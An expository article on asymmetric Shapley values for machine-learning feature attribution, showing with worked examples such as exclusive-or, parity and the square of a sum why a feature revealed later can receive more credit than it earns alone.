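# Ordered Shapley attributions: why a feature introduced later can receive more credit than when used alone

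## How credit is assigned when features are revealed in order

Asymmetric Shapley values explain a machine-learning model by crediting each input variable, or feature, with what it adds when an analyst reveals the features one at a time. The analyst chooses the order, usually putting causes before effects. This order favours early features, but a feature revealed late can still receive more credit than it would as the only predictor.

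People want to order features when several of them carry the same information. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from mobile phone networks. The configuration of a base station affects load and interference, which affect the quality of the radio channel, which affects what the customer experiences. A model can predict poor service from almost any link in that chain. An engineer looking for the root cause wants the credit to go to the configuration, and an order that begins with the configuration should put it there. Kelen and colleagues showed that this can fail, using three small examples: two features that are each independent of the target, the square of a sum, and a product.

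### Value functions, axioms and the two formulas

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its players. In machine learning the features are the players and the prediction is what they earn. Before anyone can divide it, someone has to choose a value function v(S), which gives a number to every set S of features: what the model achieves when it has only those features to go on. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), who introduced the asymmetric version in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use the conditional expectation of the prediction. For a model f and a data point x,

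v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

Suppose a model predicts a person's income from age and education, and the person is forty and has a degree. The value of the empty set is the average prediction over the whole population. The value of {age} is the average prediction over all forty-year-olds, whatever their education. The value of both features together is the model's prediction for this person.

An older method, which requires less computation, fills in the missing features by drawing them from the whole population, ignoring those already revealed. Frye and colleagues object that this produces impossible people, such as a husband who has never married. It also hides the information that features share, and the order is meant to determine how credit for that information is divided. Suppose the model uses only X2, so that f(x) = x2, and X2 is a copy of X1. Conditioning on X1 also fixes X2, so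 X1 alone is worth as much as X2 alone. If X2 is instead drawn from the whole population, X1 is worth nothing, and no ordering can give it credit.

van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), who apply asymmetric values to cancer prognosis in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, also insist on conditioning. They remark that under the cheaper choice the symmetric and asymmetric credits come out the same. That is true of the linear model they work through, but not in general: if a model multiplies two features, what one of them adds depends on whether the other has already entered. A third value function, from Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) in *Causal Shapley Values*, imagines setting the features in S by intervention instead of observing them. For features with no dependence and no causal link between them, all three choices agree.

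Whatever the value function, the total to divide is v(N) − v(∅), where N is the set of all n features. Four axioms constrain the division:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its credits are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Nullity: a feature that adds nothing to any set of other features gets zero.
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every set S that contains neither i nor j, then i and j get equal credit.

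Exactly one rule satisfies all four, the Shapley value:

φ(i) = Σ (1/n!) · [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ].

The sum runs over all n! orders of the features, and P is the set of features that come before i in a given order. Each bracketed term is the amount feature i adds when it enters, and the formula averages these amounts over all orders, with equal weight on each.

The asymmetric Shapley value (ASV) keeps the brackets and changes the weights. For any non-negative weights w(π) on the orders π that sum to 1,

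φʷ(i) = Σ w(π) · [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ].

Two features can be revealed in only two orders. If the order (1, 2) has all the weight, feature 1 gets v(1) − v(∅) and feature 2 gets v(1, 2) − v(1).

Three of the axioms hold for any such choice of weights. Efficiency holds because, as Heskes and colleagues point out, the additions within one order telescope. For two features, [v(1) − v(∅)] + [v(1, 2) − v(1)] = v(1, 2) − v(∅). Every order gives the same total, so the weighted average does too. Linearity holds because each bracketed difference is linear in v, and nullity holds because each difference is zero for a feature that never adds anything.

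Frye and colleagues write that ASVs "uniquely satisfy" these three axioms, which is slightly too strong. The underlying theorem, which Robert Weber published in 1988 and Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026) restate in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, also requires monotonicity, meaning that if adding features never lowers the value, no feature may get negative credit. Without monotonicity, rules that give some orders negative weights can also satisfy the axioms. For example, if the order (1, 2) has a weight of 2 and the order (2, 1) has a weight of −1, the weights still sum to 1 and the three axioms still hold. But if each feature alone is worth 1 and the two together are also worth 1, feature 1 receives 2 and feature 2 receives −1. Even with monotonicity, the theorem identifies a family of rules, one for each way of weighting the orders, and the analyst has to choose among them.

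### Why drop symmetry

Frye and colleagues begin their argument with the premise of the symmetry axiom, which is that v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S ∪ {j}) agree for every S. In terms of the conditional expectation, this means that learning feature i changes the expected prediction exactly as learning feature j would, whatever else the analyst already knows. This can happen if neither feature matters at all, but the nullity axiom already covers that case. They argue that it more commonly happens when the features have a one-to-one relation, so that each determines the other.

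Suppose that X1 causes X2 and that X2 is an exact copy of X1. The symmetry rule splits the credit equally between them. An analyst who has reason to believe that X1 came first may prefer to give X1 all the credit. The order (X1, X2) does this because X1 is added first and provides all the information the two features contain, so X2 adds nothing.

Others accept the even split. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, consider f = 10⁶·x1 + x2, where x1 is 10⁶ times x2. x1 looks far more important because its coefficient and spread are much larger, but the two Shapley values are equal. They find this "quite reasonable" because f can be written as a function of either variable alone. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, also consider equal credit for such pairs a desirable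 property of their method.

Both sides are right about the mathematics. The value function for a pair of exact copies is the same whichever one is the original, so a rule based only on the value function can't distinguish the original from the copy. Giving one more credit requires outside knowledge of causes or history. The "copier attack" described by Lee and colleagues is a commercial version of the same argument. If a method pays data contributors by their Shapley values, someone who copies another contributor's work takes part of that contributor's pay.

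To turn causal knowledge into weights, Frye and colleagues propose a plain rule. In the version that Frye and colleagues published in 2020 it reads:

w(π) ∝ 1 if every known ancestor comes before its descendants in π, and 0 otherwise.

An ancestor of a feature is anything that causes it, directly or indirectly. All orders that place known ancestors before their descendants get equal weight, and all others get none. Frye and colleagues call this the distal approach because it favours distant or root causes. The proximate approach places descendants first. If the analyst has no causal knowledge, no order is ruled out, and both approaches give the ordinary Shapley value.

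van de Wiel and colleagues have an example small enough to write out. Genes G influence the state of a disease D, and there is a third feature C, say age, whose place relative to the other two is open. The only restriction is that G precedes D. Three of the six orders satisfy it, namely GDC, GCD and CGD, and each gets weight 1/3. Feature D therefore enters after G alone in one order out of three, and after both G and C in the other two. Its credit is

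(1/3) · [v(G, D) − v(G)] + (2/3) · [v(G, D, C) − v(G, C)].

The rule does not require a complete causal graph. For census data, Frye and colleagues place four features (age, sex, native country and race) ahead of eight others and impose no other order. That keeps 4!·8! = 967,680 orders out of about 479 million, or one in 495. In *Beyond Shapley*, Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) state the rule in terms of graphs, giving the same weight to every topological ordering of the causal graph, meaning every order in which all arrows point forward. Game theorists had the idea well before machine learning researchers did. Lee and colleagues credit this kind of precedence Shapley value to a 1992 paper by Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern. The software package *shapr* (2025) computes asymmetric values in R and Python from a user-supplied partial causal ordering.

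### From single predictions to explained variance

The credits so far are for a single prediction. To measure how much a feature matters across a dataset, Frye and colleagues average its credits, which they do for classifiers. They divide the probability that the model gives to the true class among the features, and the averaged credits split up the model's accuracy.

In regression, where the model predicts a number, the same average is useless because it is zero for every feature in every order, as Kelen and colleagues show with the law of total expectation. Averaged over the data, E[f(X) | X_S] equals E[f(X)] for every set S, so v(S ∪ {i}) and v(S) have the same average and their difference averages to zero. A feature's positive contributions to some predictions are cancelled by its negative contributions to others. This doesn't happen with classifiers because the class whose probability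 enters the calculation varies across data points along with the features.

Many practitioners average the absolute values of the credits instead. Kelen and colleagues object that this average has no theoretical foundation, which makes it hard to prove anything about it. Their own remedy is to change what the features are dividing. In place of the prediction they use its squared error, (t − v(S))², where t is the true value of the target T at the data point. A model trained on squared error approximates the best possible predictor, E[T | X]. For such a model the average squared error is the variance of T that remains once the features in S have done their work. What they have removed is the explained variance:

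L(S) = Var(T) − E[ (T − E[T | S])² ].

There is a simpler expression for it. Write m for the best guess E[T | S] and r for the remainder T − m. Given S, the remainder averages to zero, so r has no covariance with m or with any other function of the features in S. The variances then add up: Var(T) = Var(m) + Var(r). The second term is the average squared error, and subtracting it from Var(T) leaves the first. Hence

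L(S) = Var(E[T | S]).

For a single feature X, L(X) = Var(E[T | X]) measures how much the best guess of the target, E[T | X], varies with X. This is the feature's stand-alone credit, the amount it explains as the only predictor. A feature that doesn't change the best guess has L(X) = 0, even if it affects the target in another way, such as by making it more variable.

Several lines of work use the same quantity. Owen and Prieur define the value of a set of inputs as the variance of the conditional expectation. Covert and colleagues define it as the reduction in the model's expected loss, which is equivalent for squared error and an optimal model. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) uses a value function that rises from −Var(f(X)) with no features to 0 with all of them. Each gain is again a difference in explained variance, but of the model's own output.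 Statisticians have done something similar for linear regression since 1980, averaging each variable's increase in R² (the explained share of the variance) over all orders.

The model's output can also serve as the target when the model is not an optimal predictor. Kelen and colleagues suggest setting T = f(X), because any function is the best predictor of itself. The same mathematics then applies, but the credits describe the model rather than the real-world outcome it predicts.

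### The two-feature identity

Take two features and the order (X1, X2). With no features L is zero, so X1 gets L(X1). X2 gets what is left of the joint explained variance, L(X1, X2) − L(X1). To compare this with what X2 would earn alone, define the interaction term

W = L(X1, X2) − L(X1) − L(X2).

It is positive when the pair explains more than its parts do separately, and negative when the parts overlap. Substituting it into the credit of X2 gives

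credit of X1 = L(X1), credit of X2 = L(X2) + W.

The first feature always gets its stand-alone credit. The second gets its stand-alone credit plus the whole interaction W, whatever its sign. The second feature therefore gets more than its stand-alone credit exactly when W is positive.

In the order (X2, X1), the roles swap. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so each feature gets L(Xi) + W/2. Owen and Prieur reach the same result in another form, where X1's share is half the total plus half of L(X1) − L(X2).

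| How the features enter | Credit of X1 | Credit of X2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each as the only predictor | L(X1) | L(X2) | L(X1) + L(X2) |
| X1 first | L(X1) | L(X2) + W | L(X1, X2) |
| X2 first | L(X1) + W | L(X2) | L(X1, X2) |
| Both orders equally (Shapley) | L(X1) + W/2 | L(X2) + W/2 | L(X1, X2) |

Using only the order (X1, X2), instead of averaging equally over both orders, therefore moves W/2 of the credit from X1 to X2. When W is negative, credit moves from X2 to X1 instead, which is the case ordered credit was designed for.

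A later feature can get more credit than the other feature without getting more than it would alone. Suppose L(X1) = 10, L(X2) = 30 and W = −5. X2 comes second and gets 25, which is more than X1's 10 because X2 is the better predictor, but 5 less than X2 would get alone. The puzzling case is one like L(X1) = 50, L(X2) = 5 and W = 10, where X2 gets 15. That is less than X1's 50 but three times what X2 would get alone.

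W is also bounded. Adding a feature can never reduce explained variance, so the pair explains at least as much as the better of the two features, and W is at least minus the smaller of L(X1) and L(X2). The pair can't explain more than the total variance of the target, so W is at most Var(T) − L(X1) − L(X2). This upper bound is largest when neither feature explains any variance alone.

Kelen and colleagues prove that, for any number of features in a given order, each feature gets its stand-alone credit plus the interaction between it and the set of all its predecessors. They print these amounts with a minus sign because each feature lowers the remaining variance. An ASV averages the credit over the permitted orders. In the example with genes (G), disease state (D) and age (C), the disease state gets L(D) + (1/3)·W(D; G) + (2/3)·W(D; {G, C}), where L(D) is its stand-alone credit, W(D; G) is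 the interaction between D and G, and W(D; {G, C}) is the interaction between D and the block formed by G and C. Some predecessors can raise a late feature's credit while others lower it, and the credit shows only the net result.

### Duplicate and overlapping features in numbers

Let X1 have variance 1, let X2 be an exact copy of it, and let T = 2·X1 + noise, where the noise is independent and has variance 1. The variance of T is then 5. Each feature alone explains 4, and the two together also explain 4, so W = 4 − 4 − 4 = −4, the lowest value it can take. For duplicates in general, W = −L, where L is the credit either copy gets alone. Whichever feature is revealed first gets 4, and the other gets 4 − 4 = 0. The Shapley value gives each feature 4 − 2 = 2.

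Real features overlap less neatly. Heskes and colleagues use a model of bicycle rentals that uses only the temperature, X2, which is influenced by the season, X1. Suppose both features have variance 1, the model's output is X2 itself, and the expected temperature given the season is 0.6·X1. The season then explains 0.6² = 0.36 of the output's variance and the temperature explains all of it, so W = 1 − 0.36 − 1 = −0.36. With the season first, the season gets 0.36 and the temperature 0.64. The Shapley values are 0.18 for the season and 0.82 for the temperature. Putting the season, the root cause, first therefore doubles its credit and reduces by the same amount the credit of the temperature, through which the season acts.

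From census data with this kind of overlap, Frye and colleagues describe a general pattern in which ancestors placed first get at least as much credit as they do under symmetric Shapley values. They divided a classifier's accuracy rather than variance, but the algebra is the same for any value function once v(∅) is subtracted. With two features, the pattern holds only when W is zero or negative. The ancestor gets L(X1) when it must go first and L(X1) + W/2 under symmetric Shapley values, so it gets less credit by going first if W is positive.

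## Two features that are each independent of the target

In their first example, Kelen and colleagues take two features that are each independent of the target but together determine it. When the analyst reveals X1 and then X2, X2 gets all the credit. Kelen and colleagues don't specify the function, but the simplest one that fits is exclusive-or, which equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A hallway light with a switch at each end works like this. Flipping either switch changes the light, so someone who can see only one switch can't tell whether the light is on.

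Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coins that land on 0 or 1, and let T = 1 when they differ.

| X1 | X2 | T | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Of the two rows where X1 is 0, one has T = 0 and the other has T = 1. The same is true of the two rows where X1 is 1. The chance that T = 1 is therefore 1/2 whatever the value of X1 and, by the same argument, whatever the value of X2. The two coins together determine T.

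### Pairwise and mutual independence

Two variables are independent if the probability of every combination of their values is the product of the separate probabilities. X1 = 0 and T = 0 each have probability 1/2, and they occur together only in the first row, which has probability 1/4 = 1/2 · 1/2. The same is true of every other combination of X1 and T, and of all combinations of X2 and T and of the two coins. The three variables are therefore pairwise independent, meaning that each pair is independent.

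Mutual independence also requires the joint probability of all three values to factor, which would give each of the eight possible triples probability 1/2 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/8. In the table, four triples have probability 1/4 and the other four never occur, so the three variables are pairwise but not mutually independent. Any two of them determine the third (X1, for instance, is 1 exactly when X2 and T differ), so any of the three could be the target and the credits would be the same.

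Methods that compare the target with one feature at a time find no relationship here. In *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020) applied several such methods to 10,000 samples from this distribution. Correlation was 0 for both coins, as were three measures that can also detect nonlinear dependence. Models trained on a single coin did no better than a model with no features.

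### Credit for the second coin

Knowing either coin alone leaves the best guess of T at 1/2, so L(X1) = L(X2) = 0. The variance of T is 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, and the two coins together explain all of it. The interaction term W is therefore 1/4, the largest value possible for a target with this variance. In the order (X1, X2), X1 gets 0 and X2 gets 1/4. In the order (X2, X1), the credits swap, and the Shapley value gives each coin 1/8.

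When the target is the exclusive-or of two features, the feature introduced first receives no credit, whereas it would receive all the credit if the two features were exact copies. An analyst who puts a root cause first to make sure it gets credit therefore gives it none in the exclusive-or case.

X1 adds 1/4 when X2 is already known, so it is not a null feature, and the nullity axiom doesn't require its credit to be zero. Its credit is zero because the order (X1, X2) counts only what X1 adds before X2 is known. The symmetry axiom would have ruled out this result. The only set that contains neither coin is the empty set, and both coins add 0 to it, so the axiom requires them to get equal credit.

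*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) defines marginal importance, which is the same as stand-alone credit, and conditional importance, which is what a feature adds once all the others are known. Both coins have a marginal importance of 0 and a conditional importance of 1/4. An ordered attribution of two features uses marginal importance for the first and conditional importance for the second, so the coins receive different credit only because they are measured differently.

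A widely used importance score has the same flaw without anyone choosing an order. Fryer and colleagues trained XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees, on the exclusive-or data and looked at its built-in score, which credits a feature with the improvement at the splits that use it. The model classified perfectly, but one coin scored about 1 and the other about 0. Which coin got the 1 could go either way. The probable reason is that a tree has to split on one coin first, which gains nothing, and the split on the other coin then collects the entire improvement. Fryer and colleagues call the result "intuitively misleading", since the coins matter equally. Every Shapley-based method they tried gave the two coins equal credit. (A generalized additive model, which only adds up functions of single features, would predict 1/2 everywhere and give both coins zero.)

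### One prediction

The same thing happens in the explanation of a single prediction. At the point (1, 0), the model correctly predicts 1. With no features revealed, the expected prediction is 0.5. Learning that X1 = 1 leaves it at 0.5, because X2 could still be either value. Then learning that X2 = 0 raises it to 1, so X1 gets 0 and X2 gets +0.5.

At (0, 1) the credits are again 0 and +0.5, and at (0, 0) and (1, 1) they are 0 and −0.5. X2's credits average to zero over the four points, as they must in regression, but their squares average to 0.25, the variance that X2 explains when it is added second. X1 gets 0 at every point, so no method of averaging its credits can give it a nonzero contribution.

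Yet at (1, 0) the prediction depends on X1 as much as on X2, since changing either coin alone would turn it from 1 to 0. The Shapley value gives each coin +0.25. Using another value function would not change the attributions, since all of them give the same values for independent coins with no causal link.

### Biased and correlated coins

Real features are rarely exactly independent of the target, but the effect doesn't require them to be. Suppose each coin lands on 1 with probability 0.25. T is then 1 with probability 2 · 0.25 · 0.75 = 0.375, and its variance is 0.375 · 0.625 = 0.234375. Seeing one coin now helps a little in predicting T. If X1 = 0, T is 1 only when X2 = 1, which has probability 0.25. If X1 = 1, T is 1 only when X2 = 0, which has probability 0.75. The best guess of T differs by 0.5 between the two cases, so its variance is 0.5² · 0.25 · 0.75 = 0.046875, which is the stand-alone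 credit of either coin. The coin that comes second gets 0.234375 − 0.046875 = 0.1875, four times as much.

If each coin lands on 1 with probability q, a coin used alone gets a credit of (1 − 2q)² · q(1 − q). The second coin gets q(1 − q), because once X1 is known, T is either X2 or 1 − X2, and both have that variance. This is 1/(1 − 2q)² times the credit the second coin would get alone.

| Probability of landing on 1 | Stand-alone credit | Total variance | Credit of the second coin | Second ÷ alone |
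|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | no finite ratio |
| 0.4 | 0.0096 | 0.2496 | 0.24 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 0.046875 | 0.234375 | 0.1875 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.0576 | 0.1476 | 0.09 | about 1.6 |

The excess shrinks as the coins become more biased. If both features are rare events, they seldom occur together, so exclusive-or is almost the same as a sum.

The two features can also be correlated with each other. Let X1 be a fair coin and let X2 be a copy of it that is wrong, at random, one time in ten. T again indicates whether the two differ. Each feature is still independent of T, because an error is equally likely whichever value X1 has and whichever value X2 has. Together they determine T, so they aren't redundant, even though their correlation is 0.8. The variance of T is 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09, and whichever feature comes second gets credit for all of it.

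In this version, the ordered credit is easier to defend. X1 causes X2, so X1 comes first in the causal order and gets zero credit. Changing X1 would also change its copy, X2, and leave the error as it was, so someone looking for the root cause of errors is right to look past X1. With two independent coins, X1 also gets zero credit, even though changing it always flips T. An analyst can't tell from the credits alone which situation applies.

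### Parity of three bits

Exclusive-or extends to any number of bits as parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. With three independent fair bits, T is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 after one or two of them are seen, because any unseen bit can change the result. Each single feature and each pair therefore explains 0, and all three together explain 1/4. In the order (X1, X2, X3) the credits are 0, 0 and 1/4. The Shapley value of each bit is 1/12, because each bit comes last, and so receives the 1/4, in a third of the orders.

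Partial causal knowledge gives an intermediate result. If the analyst knows only that X1 causes X2, X3 can enter anywhere, which leaves three orders: (1, 2, 3), (1, 3, 2) and (3, 1, 2). X2 comes last in two of them and X3 in one, so X2 gets 1/6, X3 gets 1/12, and X1, the only feature the analyst knows to cause another, gets 0.

Computing W for every pair of features before trusting an order can miss an interaction. If the target is the parity of three fair bits, every pairwise W is 0, and the interaction appears only between the last bit and the other two taken as a block.

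### The same case in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. The mutual information I(T; X) is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about T. For exclusive-or, I(T; X1) = I(T; X2) = 0, but the two features together provide 1 bit. Once X1 is known, X2 provides that whole bit, so I(T; X2 | X1) = 1.

These numbers are also ordered credits, but under a different loss. Covert and colleagues show that if a classifier is optimal and its loss is cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true class), the value of a set S is I(T; X_S). A feature i added after S therefore receives a credit of I(T; X_i | X_S). The size of the effect depends on the loss. When the coins land on 1 with probability 0.25, a coin is worth about 0.14 bits alone and 0.81 bits when added second, a ratio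 of 5.7, compared with 4 for explained variance.

Synergy is information that a combination of variables provides but none of them provides alone. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the information two features provide about a target into four parts: what only the first provides, what only the second provides, what both provide (redundancy), and synergy. They illustrate synergy with exclusive-or. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, call it the "canonical example" and find its synergy by elimination. Neither input provides anything alone, so the first three parts are zero and the one bit the inputs provide together must be synergy.

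Most cases are less clear. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026), a review, explains that measuring the information from each feature and from the pair gives three equations for four unknown parts. Researchers have proposed many ways to supply the missing equation, and these give different results on concrete systems.

An ordered attribution needs only W, not the full split. In bits, W is the difference I(T; X2 | X1) − I(T; X2). Williams and Beer show that this difference equals synergy minus redundancy, so it can be zero when both are large. Griffith and Koch construct such a case with a target that consists of a letter and a digit, each carrying one bit. Both features reveal the letter, and the digit is the exclusive-or of a second bit in each feature. Each feature alone provides 1 bit and the pair provides 2, so W = 0 and the second feature gets exactly its stand-alone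 credit. However, that credit is for revealing the letter when the feature is used alone and for completing the digit when it is introduced second. An analyst who sees W = 0 could easily conclude, wrongly, that the features don't interact.

With three features, the usual generalisation of this difference fails. Williams and Beer calculate that it is +1 bit both for the parity of three fair bits and for three exact copies of the target, although these are opposite cases. Ordered credit distinguishes them because it depends on the interaction between a feature and all its predecessors taken together, which for the last feature is +1 bit under parity and −1 bit for the copies.

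The causal structure can determine whether a feature may gain or lose credit when it is introduced later. Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Dark Matter* that redundancy is at least as large as synergy in any chain where each variable depends only on the one before it. So if the season affects bicycle rentals only through the temperature, the feature introduced later can't receive more credit than it would alone. They also prove that synergy is at least as large as redundancy when independent causes share a common effect, as the two coins do. The usual example of asymmetric credit is a chain, but many real outcomes have several causes.

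Liardi and colleagues drew distributions at random and found that synergy increasingly dominates redundancy as the number of variables grows. Among normally distributed systems of eight variables, they needed more than a thousand draws to find one with more redundancy than synergy. But real systems are not drawn at random. Evolution, for example, may favour redundancy because it protects organisms against internal errors and noise. Liardi and colleagues write that nobody yet knows whether large real systems are as dominated by synergy as random ones.

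## The square of a sum

With exclusive-or, neither feature helps to predict the target alone. In the second example from Kelen and colleagues each feature does help, and the two features play identical roles, but the one that enters second still gets three times as much credit as the other. X1 and X2 are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is

T = (2X1 + 2X2)².

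The energy of two overlapping sound waves behaves like the square of a sum. It is high when the waves push in the same direction and low when they cancel, so someone who knows only one wave can roughly guess the energy but can't tell whether the waves will reinforce each other or cancel.

### The three terms and their variances

Multiplying out the square gives

T = 4X1² + 8X1X2 + 4X2².

The square of a standard normal variable has variance 2, so 4X1² has variance 16 · 2 = 32, and so does 4X2². The product X1X2 has variance 1, so the cross term 8X1X2 has variance 64. The three terms are uncorrelated, so their variances sum to 32 + 64 + 32 = 128. The total can also be found directly from 2X1 + 2X2, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 8. The square of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance s² has variance 2s⁴, which here is 2 · 64 = 128.

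For someone who knows only X1, the best guess of T is

E[T | X1] = 4X1² + 8X1 · E[X2] + 4E[X2²] = 4X1² + 4.

The cross term drops out because X2 is as likely to be negative as positive. What remains has variance 32, so L(X1) = 32 and, by symmetry, L(X2) = 32. Together the two features determine T and explain its full variance of 128. The interaction term W is therefore 128 − 32 − 32 = 64, which is the variance of the cross term. Whichever feature comes second receives all of it.

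| How the features enter | Credit of X1 | Credit of X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each as the only predictor | 32 | 32 |
| X1 first | 32 | 96 |
| X2 first | 96 | 32 |
| Both orders equally (Shapley) | 64 | 64 |

An analyst who puts X1 first in order to favour it therefore cuts its credit from 64 to 32.

Engineers who study how a model's inputs affect its output also use marginal and conditional importance, expressed as shares of the total variance. They call an input's marginal share its first-order Sobol' index, here 0.25, and its conditional share its total Sobol' index, here 0.75. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) explains that when inputs are independent, the first-order indices leave out interactions, while the total indices count each interaction once for every input involved. In this example, the first-order indices add up to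 0.5 and the total indices to 1.5.

When inputs are independent, a feature's total index is never smaller than its first-order index. Two independent features have no overlap that could be credited to whichever comes first. Putting one of them first therefore can't raise its credit above its Shapley value, and lowers it if the two interact.

### Squares without a cross term

A nonlinear effect of a single feature doesn't cause the problem, although Kelen and colleagues label this example "Nonlinearity". If the target were 4X1² + 4X2², each feature would get 32 in either order.

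In a simulation by van de Wiel and colleagues, the outcome depends on a gene G, the square of a disease state D, other features and noise. G partly causes D, but the outcome has no cross term multiplying G by D. Under symmetric Shapley values, G gets 0.25 of the outcome's variance and D gets 0.50. When G must precede D, G gets 0.48 and D gets 0.26. The order has the effect its users want here because G and D share information about the outcome and don't interact.

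An estimation error seen in the same simulation would exaggerate the effect in Kelen and colleagues' example. One way to measure what a set of features explains is to fit a new model to those features only. When van de Wiel and colleagues did this, their models without D contained only straight-line terms, so they missed the curved relation between G and the outcome that arises through D. In the square of a sum, X1 has no correlation with T, since large positive and large negative values of X1 both go with a high T. A straight line fitted to X1 would therefore explain nothing. An analyst who used one for X1 alone and a flexible model for the pair would give X1 a credit of 0 instead of 32, and X2 the full 128.

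### Unequal weights and nonzero means

The three-to-one ratio depends on the coefficients in the example. If T = (aX1 + bX2)², with independent standard normal features, X2 alone explains 2b⁴ of the variance. When X2 comes second, it also gets the variance of the cross term, 4a²b², so its credit is 1 + 2a²/b² times its stand-alone credit. This factor grows as b gets smaller relative to a. For T = (3X1 + X2)², which has a total variance of 200, X2 explains only 2 when used alone but gets 38 when added after X1.

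Moving the features away from zero has the opposite effect. Suppose that both have mean m, and let T = (X1 + X2)². Each feature alone now explains 16m² + 2, and the cross term still adds 4. When m = 0, a feature's credit is 2 alone and 6 when introduced second, the same ratio as before, but when m = 1 the credits are 18 and 22. When the sum seldom changes sign, a higher value of either feature nearly always means a higher T, and the square behaves more like a straight line. Many real quantities, such as prices or ages, are never negative, so a threefold difference may be unusual for them even when the outcome depends on a squared sum.

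### One prediction

Suppose a model predicts T perfectly and we want to explain its prediction at x1 = x2 = 1, where T = (2 + 2)² = 16. With no features revealed, the expected prediction is the mean of T, which is 8. Learning that x1 = 1 leaves the expectation at 4 · 1² + 4 = 8, so X1 gets 0. Then learning that x2 = 1 raises it to 16, so X2 gets +8. If X2 were the only feature, learning its value would leave the expectation at 8, so X2 would get 0.

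At any point, X2 gets 4(x2² − 1) as the only predictor and

4(x2² − 1) + 8x1x2

when it comes second. The added part is the cross term, and its sign depends on whether the two values agree. At x1 = 1 and x2 = −1 the prediction is 0, and X2 gets −8. At x1 = 2 and x2 = 1 the prediction is 36. X1 gets +12 and X2 gets +16, although the value of X1 is the more unusual of the two and X2 would again get 0 alone. Symmetric Shapley values split the cross term evenly and give +20 to X1 and +8 to X2.

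Over all points, the square of X2's credit averages 32 + 64 = 96, the same amount as in the table.

### Correlated features

So far X1 and X2 have been independent, but the features analysts want to order usually share information. Now let X1 and X2 be jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation ρ, and let T = (X1 + X2)². Leaving out the earlier factor of 2 inside the bracket divides every credit by 16, so the credits of 32 and 96 from the independent case become 2 and 6.

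Knowing X1 now says something about X2. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, use two standard facts about correlated normal variables: E[X2 | X1] = ρX1 and E[X2² | X1] = 1 − ρ² + ρ²X1². Inserting them into the expanded square gives

E[T | X1] = X1² + 2ρX1² + ρ²X1² + 1 − ρ² = (1 + ρ)²X1² + 1 − ρ².

The variance of this guess is the stand-alone credit of either feature, 2(1 + ρ)⁴. The sum X1 + X2 has variance 2 + 2ρ, so the total variance of T is 2(2 + 2ρ)² = 8(1 + ρ)². The feature that comes second gets the difference,

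8(1 + ρ)² − 2(1 + ρ)⁴.

This is more than 2(1 + ρ)⁴ exactly when (1 + ρ)² < 2, which means that ρ must be below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. (At ρ = −1 the features always cancel, T is always 0 and there is no credit to divide.)

The threshold exists because correlation weakens the interaction and adds redundancy. When the features are independent, X1 does not help predict the cross term 2X1X2. When they are correlated, the expected value of the cross term given X1 is 2ρX1², so X1 alone predicts part of it. X1 also helps predict X2².

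König and colleagues found a way to measure the two influences separately. They take the best prediction of T that consists of a function of X1 plus a function of X2, and call what it leaves unexplained the pure interaction. They prove that W equals the variance of the pure interaction minus a term for the dependence between the two functions. That term adds up the part of each function's variance that the other feature could predict, plus twice the covariance of the functions. For the square of a sum, their formula gives

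W = 4(1 − ρ²)²/(1 + ρ²) − 4ρ²(1 + ρ)⁴/(1 + ρ²).

| Correlation ρ | Stand-alone credit | Credit when second | Pure interaction | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.125 | 1.875 | 1.80 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 4.15 | 7.37 | 3.54 | 0.32 |
| 0.41 | 8 | 8 | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| 0.6 | 13.11 | 7.37 | 1.20 | 6.94 |
| 1 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 32 |

As ρ rises from 0 to 1, the pure interaction falls to zero and the redundancy grows from zero to the full variance of T. The two are equal at the threshold, where the second feature receives the same credit as it would alone. At ρ = 1 the second feature adds nothing because it is a copy of the first.

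Interaction and redundancy can also cancel in a model with a product term, as they did in the example with the letter and the digit. König and colleagues consider T = X1 + X2 + √6 · X1X2, where X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.5. Each feature alone explains half of the variance, so W is zero, as it would be for T = X1 + X2 with independent features. But in the model with the product, the pure interaction makes up 26% of the variance, and redundancy offsets it exactly.

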